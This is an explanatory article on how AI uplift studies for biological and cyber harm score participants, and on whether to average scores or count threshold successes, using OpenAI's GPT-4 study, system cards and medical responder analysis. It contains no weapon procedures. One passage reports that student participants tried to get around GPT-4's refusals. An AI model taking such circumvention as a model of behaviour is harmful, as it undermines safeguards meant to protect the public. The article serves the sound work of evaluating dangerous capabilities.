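# Counting Successes or Averaging Scores in Studies of Dangerous AI Assistance

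## How uplift studies score people and summarise the results

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much an AI system improves what people can do, by comparing people who have the system with people who have only existing resources, usually the internet. In AI safety, the tasks stand in for steps towards serious harm, such as planning the production of a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. The AI systems are large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers and governments worry that such a model could give a person of modest skill help that previously only a specialist could provide.

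Many of these studies give each participant a graded score. Researchers then summarise each group's scores either by averaging them or by setting a threshold for success and counting the participants who reach it. The two methods sometimes lead to different conclusions about the same data. The model may appear to help when the scores are averaged but not when successes are counted, or the reverse.

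Researchers use the word "uplift" in different ways. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, point out that researchers at RAND, a non-profit research organisation, have used it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has used it for the help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) adds that the term is clear only once someone has specified the actor, their goal and their resources. The word also implies an improvement, which some of these studies do not find.

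### Why developers and governments run them

Large AI developers publish safety policies with risk thresholds, which are levels of capability that require stronger safeguards. One threshold set by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, is whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and deploy chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Quizzing the model alone cannot settle this, because the threshold concerns what people achieve with its help. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic lists uplift trials among the evidence it uses, along with automated tests, outside assessments and red teaming, in which experts deliberately probe a model for dangerous help. The company may skip the trials for a model that does not advance the frontier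 of AI capability, since they take a lot of effort and would probably not change the risk assessment.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the company launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would uplift people with basic scientific training who tried to develop biological weapons. Its evidence included trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans contained substantially fewer critical failures.

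Governments also have reasons to want the results of uplift studies. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 16 people with experience of running uplift studies, notes that the European Union's AI Act mandates evaluations of the most advanced models, and that New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report publicly on their safety evaluations. None of these laws specifically requires an uplift study. The EU's code of practice for developers requires state-of-the-art evaluations of each serious risk and gives human uplift studies as one example, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned an uplift trial at RAND with 157 participants, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest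 and colleagues, 2026).

### How a study runs

Researchers cannot recruit actual terrorists or criminal hackers, so they recruit people with a comparable level of skill, such as students or biologists without weapons experience. They then randomly assign each person to one of the groups, or arms. The AI arm gets the AI system and usually the internet as well, while the control arm gets only the internet. Random assignment makes the arms alike on average in talent, motivation and prior knowledge, as well as in traits that nobody thought to measure. If the AI arm then does better, the cause is either access to AI or chance, and researchers can use statistical tests to judge how far chance could account for the gap.

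*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends testing people alone, the AI system alone, and people with the AI system. The uplift is the difference between the results of people with the AI system and people alone. The AI system's own result helps explain where the uplift came from, because a system that produces a near-complete solution by itself leaves its user little to contribute.

Participants in both arms then attempt the same tasks, which can be physical. In the trial behind *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks working on five tasks in a real laboratory, without human guidance, and the researchers recorded which tasks each person completed. Far more often in this debate, participants produce a written plan or protocol, and someone has to judge how good it is.

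Experts usually score submissions with a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. The virology trial in the 2026 system card for the model Claude Mythos Preview used a detailed one. Anthropic had each submission graded out of 96 points. The rubric also contained 18 "critical-failure gates", errors that would each make the whole procedure fail, so a plan could earn many points and still be useless.

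The graders should not know which arm a plan came from. Participants cannot be blinded, since they can tell whether they are talking to a chatbot, and their expectations of it may affect how they work. Kelly and colleagues recommend that researchers strip identifying details from the submissions, shuffle them, and give them to graders who have no other part in the study. They also recommend checking how closely graders agree, because inconsistent grading adds noise that makes real effects harder to detect. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described a separate problem with the control arm. People in an internet-only arm can easily open a chatbot, whereas patients in a drug trial can rarely get the drug on their own.

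Before anyone looks at the data, the researchers should also name a primary outcome, the one result they will base the study's main conclusion on. For graded tasks, this includes choosing how to summarise the scores.

### From a list of scores to one number

The mean score is the average of the graded scores in an arm, and it uses the whole scale. A binarised score is one that researchers have recoded as 1 if it reaches a chosen mark, such as 8 out of 10, and 0 if it does not. That mark is called the score threshold, and it is unrelated to the risk threshold in a developer's safety policy. The success rate is the share of scores in an arm that are at or above the score threshold.

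A success rate is the mean of binarised scores. If 5 people out of 25 reach the score threshold, the binarised scores are five ones and twenty zeros, and their mean is 5/25, or 20 percent. Let s be a person's score and f(s) the value that the analyst assigns to it. Both methods take the mean of f(s) in each arm and compute the difference. Under the mean score, f(s) = s. Under the success rate with a threshold of 8, f(s) = 1 when s is at least 8 and f(s) = 0 otherwise. The dispute is therefore about how to recode scores before averaging them. Leaving scores unchanged gives a step from 2 to 3 the same weight as a step from 7 to 8, while binarising at 8 counts only the step from 7 to 8. Both are strong assumptions, and other choices of f lie between them, giving some credit for partial progress.

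Published studies summarise their results in different ways. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports average accuracy, which rose from about 5 percent without a language model to over 17 percent with one. Aguirre and colleagues reported completion rates for simulated cyberattacks. On the easiest of three attack chains, access to AI raised the rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills, although their estimates for completing whole attacks were generally not statistically significant. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports both mean gains and the number of people who scored at least 8 out of 10.

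The Mythos Preview system card judges one trial by an average and another by whether any single participant succeeded. For the virology trial, Anthropic had decided that the result would be notable if participants with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures. They averaged 4.3. In the other trial, ten biologists with access to the model tried to construct credible catastrophic scenarios. The standard was at least one plan that graders judged both substantially uplifted by the model and credibly executable, in a way that set the results apart from earlier models. No plan met it. The choice of summary did not change the verdict in either trial, but a future model could easily meet one kind of standard and not the other.

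Whichever summary the researchers choose, they need to know whether chance could have produced the difference between the arms. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the AI system made no difference. Many researchers call a result statistically significant when this probability is below 5 percent. A one-sided test counts only differences in which the AI arm does better, while a two-sided test counts differences in either direction. Kelly and colleagues want a stricter threshold of 0.5 percent for new claims about the effects of AI, and they advise against treating any threshold as pass or fail.

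Researchers report a confidence interval to show how large an effect might be, which a p-value does not measure. The interval is a range of plausible values for the true effect. If a study were repeated many times, 95 percent of its 95 percent confidence intervals would contain the true value. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, compared non-experts who wrote laboratory protocols using frontier models with a group that had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol, meaning the number of successes divided by the number of failures, were 4.7 times as high with the models, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. A ratio of 1 would mean the models had no effect, and the whole interval is well above that.

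Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. It matters most when a study finds no effect, because a null result from a study with low power is weak evidence of safety. A developer who wants to rule out a danger therefore needs a study that would probably have detected it.

### The same average gain in two imaginary studies

Suppose two studies each put 25 people in the control arm and 25 in the AI arm, grade them from 1 to 10, and set the score threshold at 8. In both studies the control arm averages 4 and the AI arm averages 5. The table gives the number of people at each score.

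| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, control arm | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Case A, AI arm | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Case B, control arm | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Case B, AI arm | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

In Case A the scores look as if everyone with AI access had gained one point. The usual test for a difference between means is the t-test, which divides the difference by its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance from one study to the next. The standard error depends on the variance of the scores (the average squared distance from the mean, with a small adjustment for sample size). The variance is 2.08 in each arm, so the standard error is the square root of 2.08/25 + 2.08/25, or about 0.41.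 Dividing 1 by 0.41 gives a t of about 2.45 and a one-sided p-value of about 0.009. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gain runs from about 0.2 to 1.8 points. By the usual standard this is good evidence that the AI system helps. But nobody in either arm reached 8, so both success rates are zero and an analyst who only counts successes would find no difference between the arms.

Case B has the same gain, but all of it comes from five people. The other twenty in the AI arm have the same mix of scores as the control arm, with a mean of 4. The variance is now 5.42 in the control arm and 8.50 in the AI arm, the standard error rises to about 0.75, and t falls to about 1.34. The one-sided p-value is about 0.09 and the confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 2.5, so an analyst who compares only the means would call the study inconclusive. This is partly because the five high scorers are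 so far from the rest that they account for almost 40 percent of the AI arm's variance, which makes the gain harder to distinguish from luck.

Counting gives a different result for Case B, with five people at 8 or above in the AI arm and none in the control arm. For counts this small, researchers can use Fisher's exact test, which computes the probability directly. If AI access made no difference, these five people would have scored 8 or above in either arm, and the chance that random assignment would have put all five in the AI arm is (25 × 24 × 23 × 22 × 21) / (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46), or about 0.025. This one-sided p-value is below 5 percent.

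Part of the contrast comes from statistical power. If the true gain were one point, a t-test on arms of this size would detect it at the 5 percent level about 78 percent of the time with the spread of scores in Case A, but only about 37 percent of the time with the spread in Case B. With 110 participants split evenly between the arms, the figure for Case B would rise to about 63 percent. That was the median number of participants in the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts.

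An analyst could run both tests on every study to catch the effects in both Case A and Case B, but the second test raises the chance of a false alarm. If the analyst compensates with the Bonferroni correction, which for two tests halves the significance level to 2.5 percent, Case B narrowly fails because its p-value before rounding is 0.0251.

The counts also depend heavily on the score threshold. If the researchers had set it at 7, Case A would have five successes in the AI arm and none in the control arm, with a p-value of about 0.025, the same as Case B had at the original threshold. Case B would have nine successes in the AI arm and five in the control arm, with a p-value of about 0.17. Moving the threshold by one mark would make the difference in counts significant in Case A instead of Case B, although no participant's score had changed.

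## The case for counting people who reach a threshold

The argument for counting is that a biological weapon either works or fails, although the count depends on where researchers set the score threshold. A plan that improves from 2 out of 10 to 4 would still fail, so the improvement adds little danger. If AI access instead takes one person in a hundred from a failing plan to a working one, the average score hardly changes, but the consequences could be catastrophic. Developers' risk thresholds fit this reasoning because they concern whether people could make and use a weapon with a model's help.

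OpenAI made the argument most clearly in its January 2024 study of GPT-4, which newer systems have long since surpassed. The company analysed the same scores both by averaging them and by counting the people who reached a threshold, so the study helps show what counting adds and how much data it needs.

### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

OpenAI's study had 100 participants. Fifty were biology experts with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Within each group, OpenAI randomly assigned half the people to use only the internet and half to use both the internet and GPT-4, which made four arms of 25.

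The experts in the AI arm had a research-only version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the standard version, which sometimes refused, and OpenAI observed that they spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its safeguards. If the experts gained more than the students, the reason could be their expertise or their version of the model.

Biosecurity specialists at Gryphon Scientific wrote five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. OpenAI calls the stages ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Each task involved a different biological agent so that nobody could combine the answers into a real plan. Participants did the tasks in random order during a five-hour session, and the median participant in each group finished in a little over three hours.

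The most important measure was accuracy, scored from 1 to 10 on whether an answer included all the key steps. A 10 represented successful completion of the task. A virologist scored the answers against a detailed rubric without knowing who had used GPT-4, a second expert confirmed the scores, and OpenAI checked them again with an automated grader. Under the rubric, a participant who missed a basic step received no points for more advanced steps in the same category, because the mistake would have made the later steps useless. A high score therefore required a mostly unbroken run of correct steps, which gives some support to treating high scores as different in kind from middling ones.

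Experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points more for accuracy than experts with only the internet. The difference among students was 0.25 points. The differences in completeness, a measure of how much necessary detail an answer contained, were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of tests, and the company concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift".

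OpenAI then asked whether the gain in accuracy was meaningful in practice. It could not tell from the average, because a gain of 0.88 points could come from a small improvement in nearly every answer, as in the imaginary Case A, or from large improvements in a few, as in Case B.

### From accuracy scores to counts

In an appendix, OpenAI explained why it ran a second analysis to see whether GPT-4 increased the number of tasks that people completed at or above a level of concern. In principle, only a score of 10 indicates that someone has successfully carried out a step of the process, but the company thought it reasonable to worry about scores close to 10 as well. It chose 8 as the main threshold and also tried 7, 9 and 10.

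OpenAI converted each accuracy score to 1 if it reached the chosen threshold and 0 if it didn't, then added up each person's five values. The total is the number of tasks, from zero to five, on which that person reached the threshold. The table shows this calculation for two imaginary experts.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Mean | Tasks at 8 or above | Tasks at 7 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
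| Expert A | 9 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 6.8 | 2 | 3 |
| Expert B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 0 | 5 |

Expert B has the higher mean but never reaches 8, while Expert A does much worse on one task and reaches 8 on two others. Someone who believes that only near-complete answers are dangerous should worry more about Expert A. The sum at a threshold of 8 also ranks Expert A higher, but at a threshold of 7 it ranks Expert B higher.

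OpenAI used a t-test to compare the two arms' average sums, meaning the average number of tasks on which a person reached the threshold. If f(s) is the binarised score, a person's sum is f(s₁) + … + f(s₅), and the average sum in an arm equals its five success rates added together. Using one sum per person also avoids treating the 125 scores as if they came from 125 separate people, which would overstate the evidence because people who do well on one task tend to do well on others.

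The company also ran a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the sums and checks whether people in one arm tend to rank higher. The test is useful here because it does not require the sums to follow a bell curve, and they are unlikely to when they can only be whole numbers from zero to five.

Both tests combine the five tasks. OpenAI also compared the number of people at or above the threshold on each task separately, using Barnard's exact test. Fisher's exact test, which gave a p-value of 0.025 for the imaginary Case B, treats the total number of successes as fixed and calculates the probabilities of the ways random assignment could have divided them. Barnard's test lets the total vary. It assumes that people in both arms have the same chance of success, say 10 percent, and computes the probability of a difference at least as extreme as the one observed. It repeats the calculation for every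 possible chance of success from 0 to 100 percent and takes the largest result as the p-value. For Case B, with five successes out of 25 against none, the usual form of Barnard's test gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.01. The test is often more sensitive than Fisher's when the arms are small, so it is a sensible choice for a study designed to avoid missing a danger.

One weakness of the sums is that five experts who each reach the threshold on one task add as much to the total as one expert who reaches it on all five, even though only that one expert has done well at every stage. If the fear is that one person could carry out the whole process, counting the people who reached the threshold on all five tasks would be more direct. Probably very few people did so in a study of this size.

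### What OpenAI found at each threshold

At the main threshold of 8, more people reached the level of concern with GPT-4 than without it on almost all the tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University who criticised the study, noted that more experts reached the threshold with GPT-4 than without it on all five tasks, including four compared with one on the formulation task.

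Experts with GPT-4 reached the thresholds of 7 and 8 somewhat more often than experts without it, but the increases were not significant for any single task or for the sums. OpenAI nevertheless described the effect sizes for the sums as "moderately large".

These two statements are compatible. An effect size usually expresses the gap between two arms in standard deviations (the square root of the variance). A larger study would measure that gap more precisely but would not tend to find a larger one. The p-value, by contrast, depends heavily on the number of people. By a common convention, a gap of half a standard deviation is a medium effect. With 25 people in each arm, the 95 percent confidence interval for a gap of that size would run from just below zero to just above one standard deviation. The data would therefore be consistent with both no effect and a very large one, and the gap would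 not be statistically significant in a two-sided test.

The analysis produced nothing useful at thresholds of 9 and 10, because very few people scored that high on any task except ideation. If almost nobody in either arm reaches the threshold, both success rates will be close to zero whether or not the model helps, and the difference between them will depend on one or two people.

This result is awkward for the argument. The best reason for counting is that only a 10 represents success under the rubric, but almost no one in the study scored 10. OpenAI had to use a threshold of 8 instead, which more people reached but whose link to success is a matter of judgement. An answer that scores 8 may contain one small error that a determined person would soon correct, or it may lack something essential.

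OpenAI was not reassured by the lack of statistical significance, because conventional statistics are designed mainly to avoid false positives, whereas in testing for dangerous capabilities a false negative could do far more harm. The company wanted the study to serve as a tripwire that would give warning before a model became dangerous, and such a test is of little use if it often misses the danger. On that reasoning, the moderately large effects among experts were a reason to run a bigger study.

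Newer models may make the highest thresholds more useful. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with language models outperformed experts who had only the internet on three of the four task sets that had expert results. If AI access brings many more people to the top of the scale, researchers will be able to set the threshold at real success and still have enough people to compare. A study of a strong model could then set the threshold at 10, which OpenAI could not do.

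### When one person accounts for the average

OpenAI's averages don't show whether a few people or many produced the gain. Individual scores are available for a trial from November 2026, and they illustrate well what an average can hide. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how 20 people without a scientific education each spent five hours writing a plan to recreate a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam, the company's own model, and ten used Kimi K3, another model that anyone can download. An expert scored the plans with a weighted rubric.

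Eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 scored zero, as did nine of the ten with Beam. The average was about sixteen times higher with Kimi K3 (6.6 versus 0.4), mostly because one person scored 56, about 85 percent of that group's total. Without that person, the group's average would have been roughly 1.

The average of 6.6 does not represent anyone in the trial. A count shows more accurately how little we can learn from the data about the two models. Two people scored above zero with Kimi K3 and one with Beam, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.5 on Fisher's exact test. With a score threshold of 50, the counts are one and zero, and the p-value is still 0.5.

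Someone worried about rare successes would want to know whether the plan that scored 56 could have worked, and neither the average nor the count can show that. The trial also cannot establish Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model gives novices material uplift. It had no internet-only arm, and if one novice in twenty could succeed with a model, a group of ten would still contain no successes about 60 percent of the time.

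### Responder analysis in medicine

Medical researchers have argued over the same choice for decades. A large trial can show that a drug reduces pain by a tiny amount on average, and doctors then want to know whether any patient would notice. One way to find out is a responder analysis. *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect* (Snapinn and Jiang, 2007) describes the method, which OpenAI also used. Researchers set a threshold on the measurement and compare the share of patients in each arm who reach it (the responders).

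Responder analyses are common. A psoriasis trial may count the patients whose symptoms improve by at least 75 percent, and a diet trial may count the people who lose at least 5 percent of their weight. Regulators have encouraged the practice. In draft guidance that Snapinn and Jiang quote, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) argued that questionnaires can detect very small average changes and that researchers should distinguish the average effect from a change important to an individual. The European regulator's committee on human medicines accepted either the original scale or responder rates for judging whether a benefit matters.

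This is close to OpenAI's reasoning about accuracy scores. Dworkin (2009) draws a related distinction for chronic pain trials, where researchers often confuse the importance of one patient's improvement with the importance of a difference between groups. Dworkin treats responder analysis as one of several considerations in judging a group difference, alongside the size of the effect compared with existing treatments and the drug's safety. A count therefore has a smaller role there than it would as a study's only result.

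The FDA set conditions for such thresholds in its 1998 guidance on statistics for clinical trials. Categories are most useful when they have "clear clinical relevance". Researchers should define them before the trial, because knowing the results could easily bias the choice, and should recruit enough people to make up for the information lost by using categories. OpenAI's analysis only partly meets these conditions. A score of 8 has some connection to success, but the company does not say whether it chose that threshold before seeing the data, and it acknowledges that the study could detect only very large effects. It did report results for other thresholds, which makes it harder to suspect that it picked the most convenient one.

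### The limits of the parallel

Snapinn and Jiang think that researchers should usually avoid responder analysis as the main analysis of a trial, partly because it requires more participants. The table shows how many people they calculate a trial needs for a 90 percent chance of detecting the effect of a treatment that raises the average by half a standard deviation. They assume that the measurements in both arms follow bell curves of the same width.

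| Position of the threshold | Success rate with treatment | Success rate without | People per arm to compare means | People per arm to compare success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midway between the two means | 59.9% | 40.1% | 84 | 133 |
| One standard deviation higher | 22.7% | 10.6% | 84 | 197 |
| Two standard deviations higher | 4.0% | 1.2% | 84 | 689 |

Even with the best possible threshold, counting successes requires about 60 percent more people than averaging scores. That percentage rises steeply as success becomes rarer, and success on dangerous tasks should be rare. OpenAI had 25 people per arm. If AI access raises everyone's score by a similar amount, a researcher who counts successes is much more likely to miss the effect, which is the kind of error OpenAI most wanted to avoid.

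The calculation assumes that the treatment shifts the whole distribution of scores without changing its shape, and counting does better when that assumption is wrong. Snapinn and Jiang describe a case where both arms have the same average, but the treated patients vary more, so more of them pass the threshold. Comparing averages would show no difference, but comparing success rates could. They consider such a result hard to interpret because some patients seem to benefit while others seem to be harmed.

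The interpretation is easier for dangerous tasks. A doctor has to weigh the patients a drug helps against those it harms. But if a chatbot confuses half of the people who want to build a weapon and enables a few others to build one, the failures don't make up for the successes. As Marcus put it, even one malicious expert who "gets over the hump" would be a huge problem. The case for counting is stronger in AI safety than in medicine because a patient benefits from even a small reduction in pain, while a small improvement in a useless plan may make no difference.

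Other criticisms of responder analysis also apply to studies of AI assistance. Most thresholds are arbitrary points on a continuous scale. Snapinn and Jiang observe that losing 4.9 percent of one's weight differs little from losing 5.1 percent, yet under a 5 percent threshold only the second counts as a response, and it counts the same as losing 20 percent. Marcus similarly objected that OpenAI's threshold was arbitrary and wasted information. Snapinn and Jiang recommend looking at several thresholds, as OpenAI did.

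Counting also doesn't show by itself that an effect is large enough to matter. A significance test on success rates can show only that the two rates differ. In a big enough study, a rise from 10.0 to 10.1 percent would be statistically significant, as would a tiny rise in the average. OpenAI introduced its threshold analysis to find out whether the gain was meaningful, but a significant result would have shown only that GPT-4 affected how many people reached 8. Someone would still have had to decide how large an increase is dangerous, and OpenAI acknowledged that nobody yet knew.

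The word "responder" can also mislead, because it suggests that the treatment caused the improvement. Snapinn and Jiang point out that if 30 percent of patients respond to a drug and 30 percent respond to a placebo, the drug probably caused none of the responses. A success rate for people with access to an AI system has the same problem when there is nothing to compare it with.

This can matter in practice, as *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) shows. Researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights tested a model before its release with 527 non-experts, who wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One criterion was a count, under which the model exceeded the threshold if experts rated at least 10 percent of the AI-assisted work as equivalent to an expert's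 instruction or better. It did so in all four domains, with shares from 19 percent in biology to 69 percent in chemistry.

That criterion covered only people who had used the model. For their main test of uplift, Gupta and colleagues compared average scores with and without the model. They required a statistically significant gain of at least a tenth of the scale, both when people wrote new plans and when they revised old ones. Only the radiological domain passed. The choice between counting and averaging may explain part of the disagreement, but the lack of a control arm alone means that a high share of expert-level ratings need not reflect any uplift. Only a difference in success rates between the arms can show that the model helped more people succeed.

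More recently the FDA has leaned towards using full scores. It held a public webinar on draft guidance from its series *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2023), about how to use ratings of patients' health as trial outcomes. The slides describe scores at a fixed time as "generally preferred" over responder status, which leaves room for a well-justified threshold.

Snapinn and Jiang give an example of what would justify a cut-off. If doctors use a test value to decide whether a patient needs surgery, the number of patients on each side of that value is highly relevant, even if counting them reduces statistical power. Researchers could also count the operations themselves. The medical statistician Stephen Senn (2003) makes this point more harshly about blood pressure. Trial researchers defend cut-offs as clinically relevant, but blood pressure is only a stand-in for strokes, heart disease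 and other harm. Senn thinks anyone who wants clinically relevant measures should use those outcomes.

Uplift researchers cannot follow that advice, because the outcome they care about is a working weapon. A written plan is already a stand-in for what a person could do, and a score of 8 is a cut-off on that stand-in. The FDA, in draft guidance that Snapinn and Jiang quote, wanted empirical evidence that a definition of a responder measures real benefit. Medical researchers can get that evidence by tracking how patients fare. OpenAI had no comparable evidence that people who score 8 are much more likely to succeed than people who score 7.

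## The case for averaging the full scale

It is hard to justify keeping only the distinction between a 7 and an 8 if nobody knows how much closer to success an 8 is. For more than forty years, many statisticians have advised against reducing a measurement to two categories, which they call dichotomising. They argue mainly that a study using the full scores can detect a smaller effect with the same number of people.

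*On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) illustrates the loss of information with four people spread along a scale, two on each side of a cut. In an uplift study with a score threshold of 8, the four might score 1, 7, 8 and 10. Binarising treats the 1 and the 7 as equal, so someone who wrote almost nothing useful counts the same as someone whose plan needs one more correction. It also treats the 8 and the 10 as equal, and makes the gap between 7 and 8 as large as the gap between 1 and 10.

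The practice is common anyway. MacCallum and colleagues reviewed 958 articles from three leading psychology journals and found that 110 of them dichotomised a measurement, and only 22 of those gave any reason.

### How much a threshold costs

The loss is easiest to calculate when scores follow a bell curve and AI access raises everyone's score by the same small amount, δ. The scores have standard deviation σ, and each arm has n people.

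When an analyst compares means to look for a difference of δ, the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of δ to the standard error, σ√(2/n). Squaring this ratio is convenient because the result, nδ²/(2σ²), grows in proportion to the number of participants.

An analyst who counts successes compares the success rates of the two groups. Let p be the share of people who reach the threshold, z the distance from the mean up to the threshold in standard deviations, and φ(z) the height of the standard bell curve at that point. A small gain of δ in the mean score moves only the people just below the threshold across it. Their number depends on the height of the curve, so the success rate rises by about φ(z)δ/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. A score recorded only as success or failure has a variance of p(1 − p), so with n people in each group the standard error of the difference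 is √(2p(1 − p)/n). The squared ratio of the difference to its standard error is therefore nφ(z)²δ²/(2σ²p(1 − p)).

Dividing the second squared ratio by the first cancels n, δ and σ:

relative efficiency = φ(z)² / (p(1 − p))

A relative efficiency of 0.5 means that counting successes among 100 people provides as much evidence as averaging the scores of 50.

| Share reaching the threshold (p) | z | φ(z) | Relative efficiency | Extra participants needed to make up the loss |
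|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.399 | 0.64 | 57% |
| 20% | 0.84 | 0.280 | 0.49 | 104% |
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.175 | 0.34 | 192% |
| 4% | 1.75 | 0.086 | 0.19 | 417% |

A study that needs 100 people to compare means would need about 157 to compare success rates at the best possible threshold. It would need about 517 if only 4 percent of people succeed, and roughly 1,400 if only 1 percent do. High thresholds need larger samples because hardly anyone is close enough for a small gain to move them past the threshold, and counting successes ignores improvement everywhere else on the scale. The sample sizes that Snapinn and Jiang calculated for medical trials rise in the same way.

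On the formulation task in OpenAI's study, five of the fifty experts (10 percent) reached the threshold. If the scores followed a bell curve and GPT-4 helped everyone equally, counting successes in two groups of 25 gave about as much evidence as averaging scores in two groups of nine.

Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, reached the same formula through correlations. In one example, a study of 80 people has a 78 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30. Splitting one variable at its mean lowers that chance to 57 percent, equivalent to keeping the original scores but losing 30 of the 80 people. Splitting it one standard deviation from the mean lowers the chance to 43 percent, equivalent to losing 45 people. Cohen also calculated a larger loss from splitting both variables, but that does not apply to uplift studies, because one of their variables, access to an AI system,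 has only two values to begin with.

Much of this literature concerns splitting predictors, such as a patient's age, into two groups, whereas an uplift study splits the outcome. The loss is the same for small effects when the scores follow a bell curve, but it can differ for other distributions. *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression* (Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei, 2006) reports that a split at the median is 65 percent efficient for a predictor that follows a bell curve and 48 percent efficient for one that follows an exponential distribution, in which most values are low and a few are very high. The 48 percent figure also applies to exponentially distributed scores if AI access raises everyone's score by the same percentage. But if it raises everyone's score by the same number of points, a split at the median loses nothing. The loss from using a threshold therefore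 depends on which participants gain most as well as on how the scores are distributed.

### When a few people gain a great deal

The result reverses when most people gain nothing and a few gain enough to cross the threshold. Suppose a small share of the AI arm, ε, improves by G standard deviations, from a failing score to a passing one. The mean rises by εG standard deviations and the success rate rises by ε. The relative efficiency of counting, calculated as before, is then about 1/(G²p(1 − p)), where p is the share of people who would have succeeded anyway.

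Suppose a control arm has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and about 4 percent of people in it reach 8. If AI access takes a handful of people from 4 to 9, G is about 2.2 and the relative efficiency is about 5.5, so averaging needs more than five times as many people as counting. If AI access instead gives everyone a small gain, counting needs more than five times as many people as averaging. The advantage of counting shrinks as more people make the jump, because their high scores become less unusual. Still, a large jump by a few people is the pattern in the imaginary Case B, and the one that people who favour counting fear.

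Critics of dichotomising acknowledge such exceptions. *Breaking up is Hard to Do* (Streiner, 2002) accepts the practice when a variable is highly skewed or is non-linearly related to another variable. Reflection AI's trial, in which most participants scored zero, would probably qualify. Cohen concedes that a split can strengthen a relationship when the data contain something like a step, but considers such data uncommon in the behavioural and social sciences. Even for such data, Cohen would keep the full measurements and fit a curve to them.

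Distinct groups may not be as uncommon in uplift studies as they are in psychology. A plan with one fatal error can be worthless, and a chatbot that points out the error could turn it into a working plan in a single step. Researchers can check whether this happens often enough to shape the scores. MacCallum and colleagues discuss the common defence of dichotomising that people really do fall into two groups. They reply that researchers should support this with evidence, for example by testing whether the scores look like a mixture of two separate distributions. If an uplift study's scores form one cluster near 3 and another near 9, a threshold between them loses little information. If the scores form a single hump around 5, a threshold at 8 only separates the few highest scores from the rest.

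Some outcomes need no such test. Senn thinks it natural to classify patients as cured or not cured in some trials of infection treatments, or as alive or dead at the end of a lung cancer trial. Whether a weapon works is a similarly natural division, unlike whether a written plan scores 8.

### Grading errors and movable thresholds

Experts who grade long written plans will sometimes disagree by a point, and a success threshold magnifies the disagreement. If success requires an 8 and a grader gives 7 to an answer that deserves 8, the mean score of a group of 25 falls by 0.04 points, while its success rate falls by 4 percentage points. In OpenAI's formulation task, four experts succeeded with GPT-4 and one succeeded without it, which Marcus read as experts being four times as likely to succeed with GPT-4. If one more expert without GPT-4 had scored an 8, that ratio would have been halved.

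Generous and harsh marks also roughly cancel out in an average, but not in a count of people who reach a high threshold. Many more people deserve a score just below the threshold than just above it, so generous marks create more false successes than harsh marks remove real ones. Suppose the scores people deserve follow a bell curve with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.1, and grading errors have a standard deviation of 1. About 2.8 percent of people deserve an 8 or more, but about 4.3 percent receive one. At least a third of the apparent successes are therefore mistakes, although the average score is still 4.

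Cohen considers it a misconception that rough grading makes pass or fail a more honest description than a mark out of ten. Dichotomising leaves the original errors in place and adds what Cohen calls "errors of discreteness", because people who share a category differ from one another more than people who share a score.

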